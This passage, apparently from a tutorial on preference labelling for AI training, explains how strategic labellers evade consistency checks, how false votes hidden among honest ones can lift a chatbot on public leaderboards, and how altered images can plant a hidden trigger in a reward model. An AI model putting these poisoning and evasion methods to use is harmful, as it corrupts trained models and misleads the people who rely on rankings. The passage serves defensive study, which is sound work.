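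Removing inconsistent labellers could make matters worse, because a strategic labeller can answer repeated questions the same way each time. Suppose five of 100 labellers are strategic and always consistent, and the organiser removes the 47 least consistent, all of them honest. The strategic labellers' share then rises from 5% to 9.4%. Repeated questions measure whether a person's answers are stable, which helps find careless labellers but doesn't show whether the answers are sincere.

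### Votes from the public

Some websites rank chatbots using preference labels from the public. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for one. The website can fit the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score for each chatbot instead of a reward for each answer. These scores are often on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that the higher-scoring chatbot wins a vote.

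On this scale, a few false votes can change a close ranking. Suppose a chatbot has won 1,500 of 3,000 contests against equally strong opponents. If an attacker adds 100 votes for it, it has 1,600 wins and 1,500 losses, which raises its score by 400 × log₁₀(1,600/1,500), or about 11 points. It then overtakes any rival that was less than 11 points ahead. The attacker can also lower those rivals' scores by voting against them when they meet other chatbots.

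Hiding the chatbots' names makes this harder, but a voter may recognise a chatbot from its style or from what it says about itself. If the website draws two chatbots at random from 100, a particular one appears in 2% of contests. The attacker would need about 5,000 contests to cast 100 votes for it and could vote honestly in the other 4,900. Our two colluders used the same strategy on the spam messages when they labelled honestly except on the fraud campaign.

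A website can limit the number of votes per account, but an attacker may have many accounts. It can also give more weight to accounts whose votes agree with the majority, although the attacker would earn a good record by casting 4,900 honest votes. Checking each account's votes separately for every chatbot would be more useful, because it would reveal an account that always prefers one chatbot and otherwise votes like everyone else, if the account had voted on that chatbot often enough.

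### Machines as labellers

An attacker can also corrupt preference labels by supplying the items that honest people label. Duan and colleagues did this with text-to-image models. Their attacker submits pairs consisting of an ordinary-looking image and a worse one, and people choose the first. The attacker has altered that image so that the reward model's image encoder, which turns images into features, represents it as a different subject. The reward model then learns to favour this hidden subject whenever certain words appear in a prompt.

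The attack succeeded in up to 96.9% of cases, but the attacker had to know a lot about the reward model. Gold questions wouldn't expose it, because the labels are honest. It resembles the attack in which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues added misleading images to an active learner's data, except that in this one people label the images correctly and only the program misreads them.

Duan and colleagues point out that some developers now use a machine to choose between two images. They didn't test whether a machine would also choose their altered images. Developers similarly use language models to judge other models' answers, which costs far less than paying people and provides as many labels as they want.

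Several labels from one language model are less useful than labels from several people, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model judges 85% of comparisons correctly but favours long answers too much. It is right only 40% of the time in the fifth of comparisons where the longer answer is worse, and 96% of the time in the rest. The developer has it judge each comparison five times and takes the majority. We assume that its errors are independent within each of the two groups.

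| | One judgement | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the longer answer is worse | 40% | 32% |
| Accuracy on all other comparisons | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 86% |

Voting slightly improves overall accuracy but strengthens the model's preference for long answers. A chatbot trained on these labels would learn to give longer answers, which is what RankPoison's attacker wanted, although nobody here intended harm. If the model gave the same judgement every time, voting would change nothing.

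Asking several language models helps only if they make different mistakes. Models that learned from similar text, or from each other's answers, may all favour longer answers. The Dawid-Skene model would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy, as it does with people who copy each other. A developer could check the models' choices against people's on pairs where the longer answer is worse, but would first have to suspect that length was the problem.

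Relying on one model as the judge also lets an attacker who corrupts that model influence every label. Duan and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, in which researchers poisoned an image-captioning model and so corrupted the training data of other models. A corrupted judge labels every comparison, whereas a strategic labeller with a small share of the work may never see some of them and has to choose carefully which ones to lie about.
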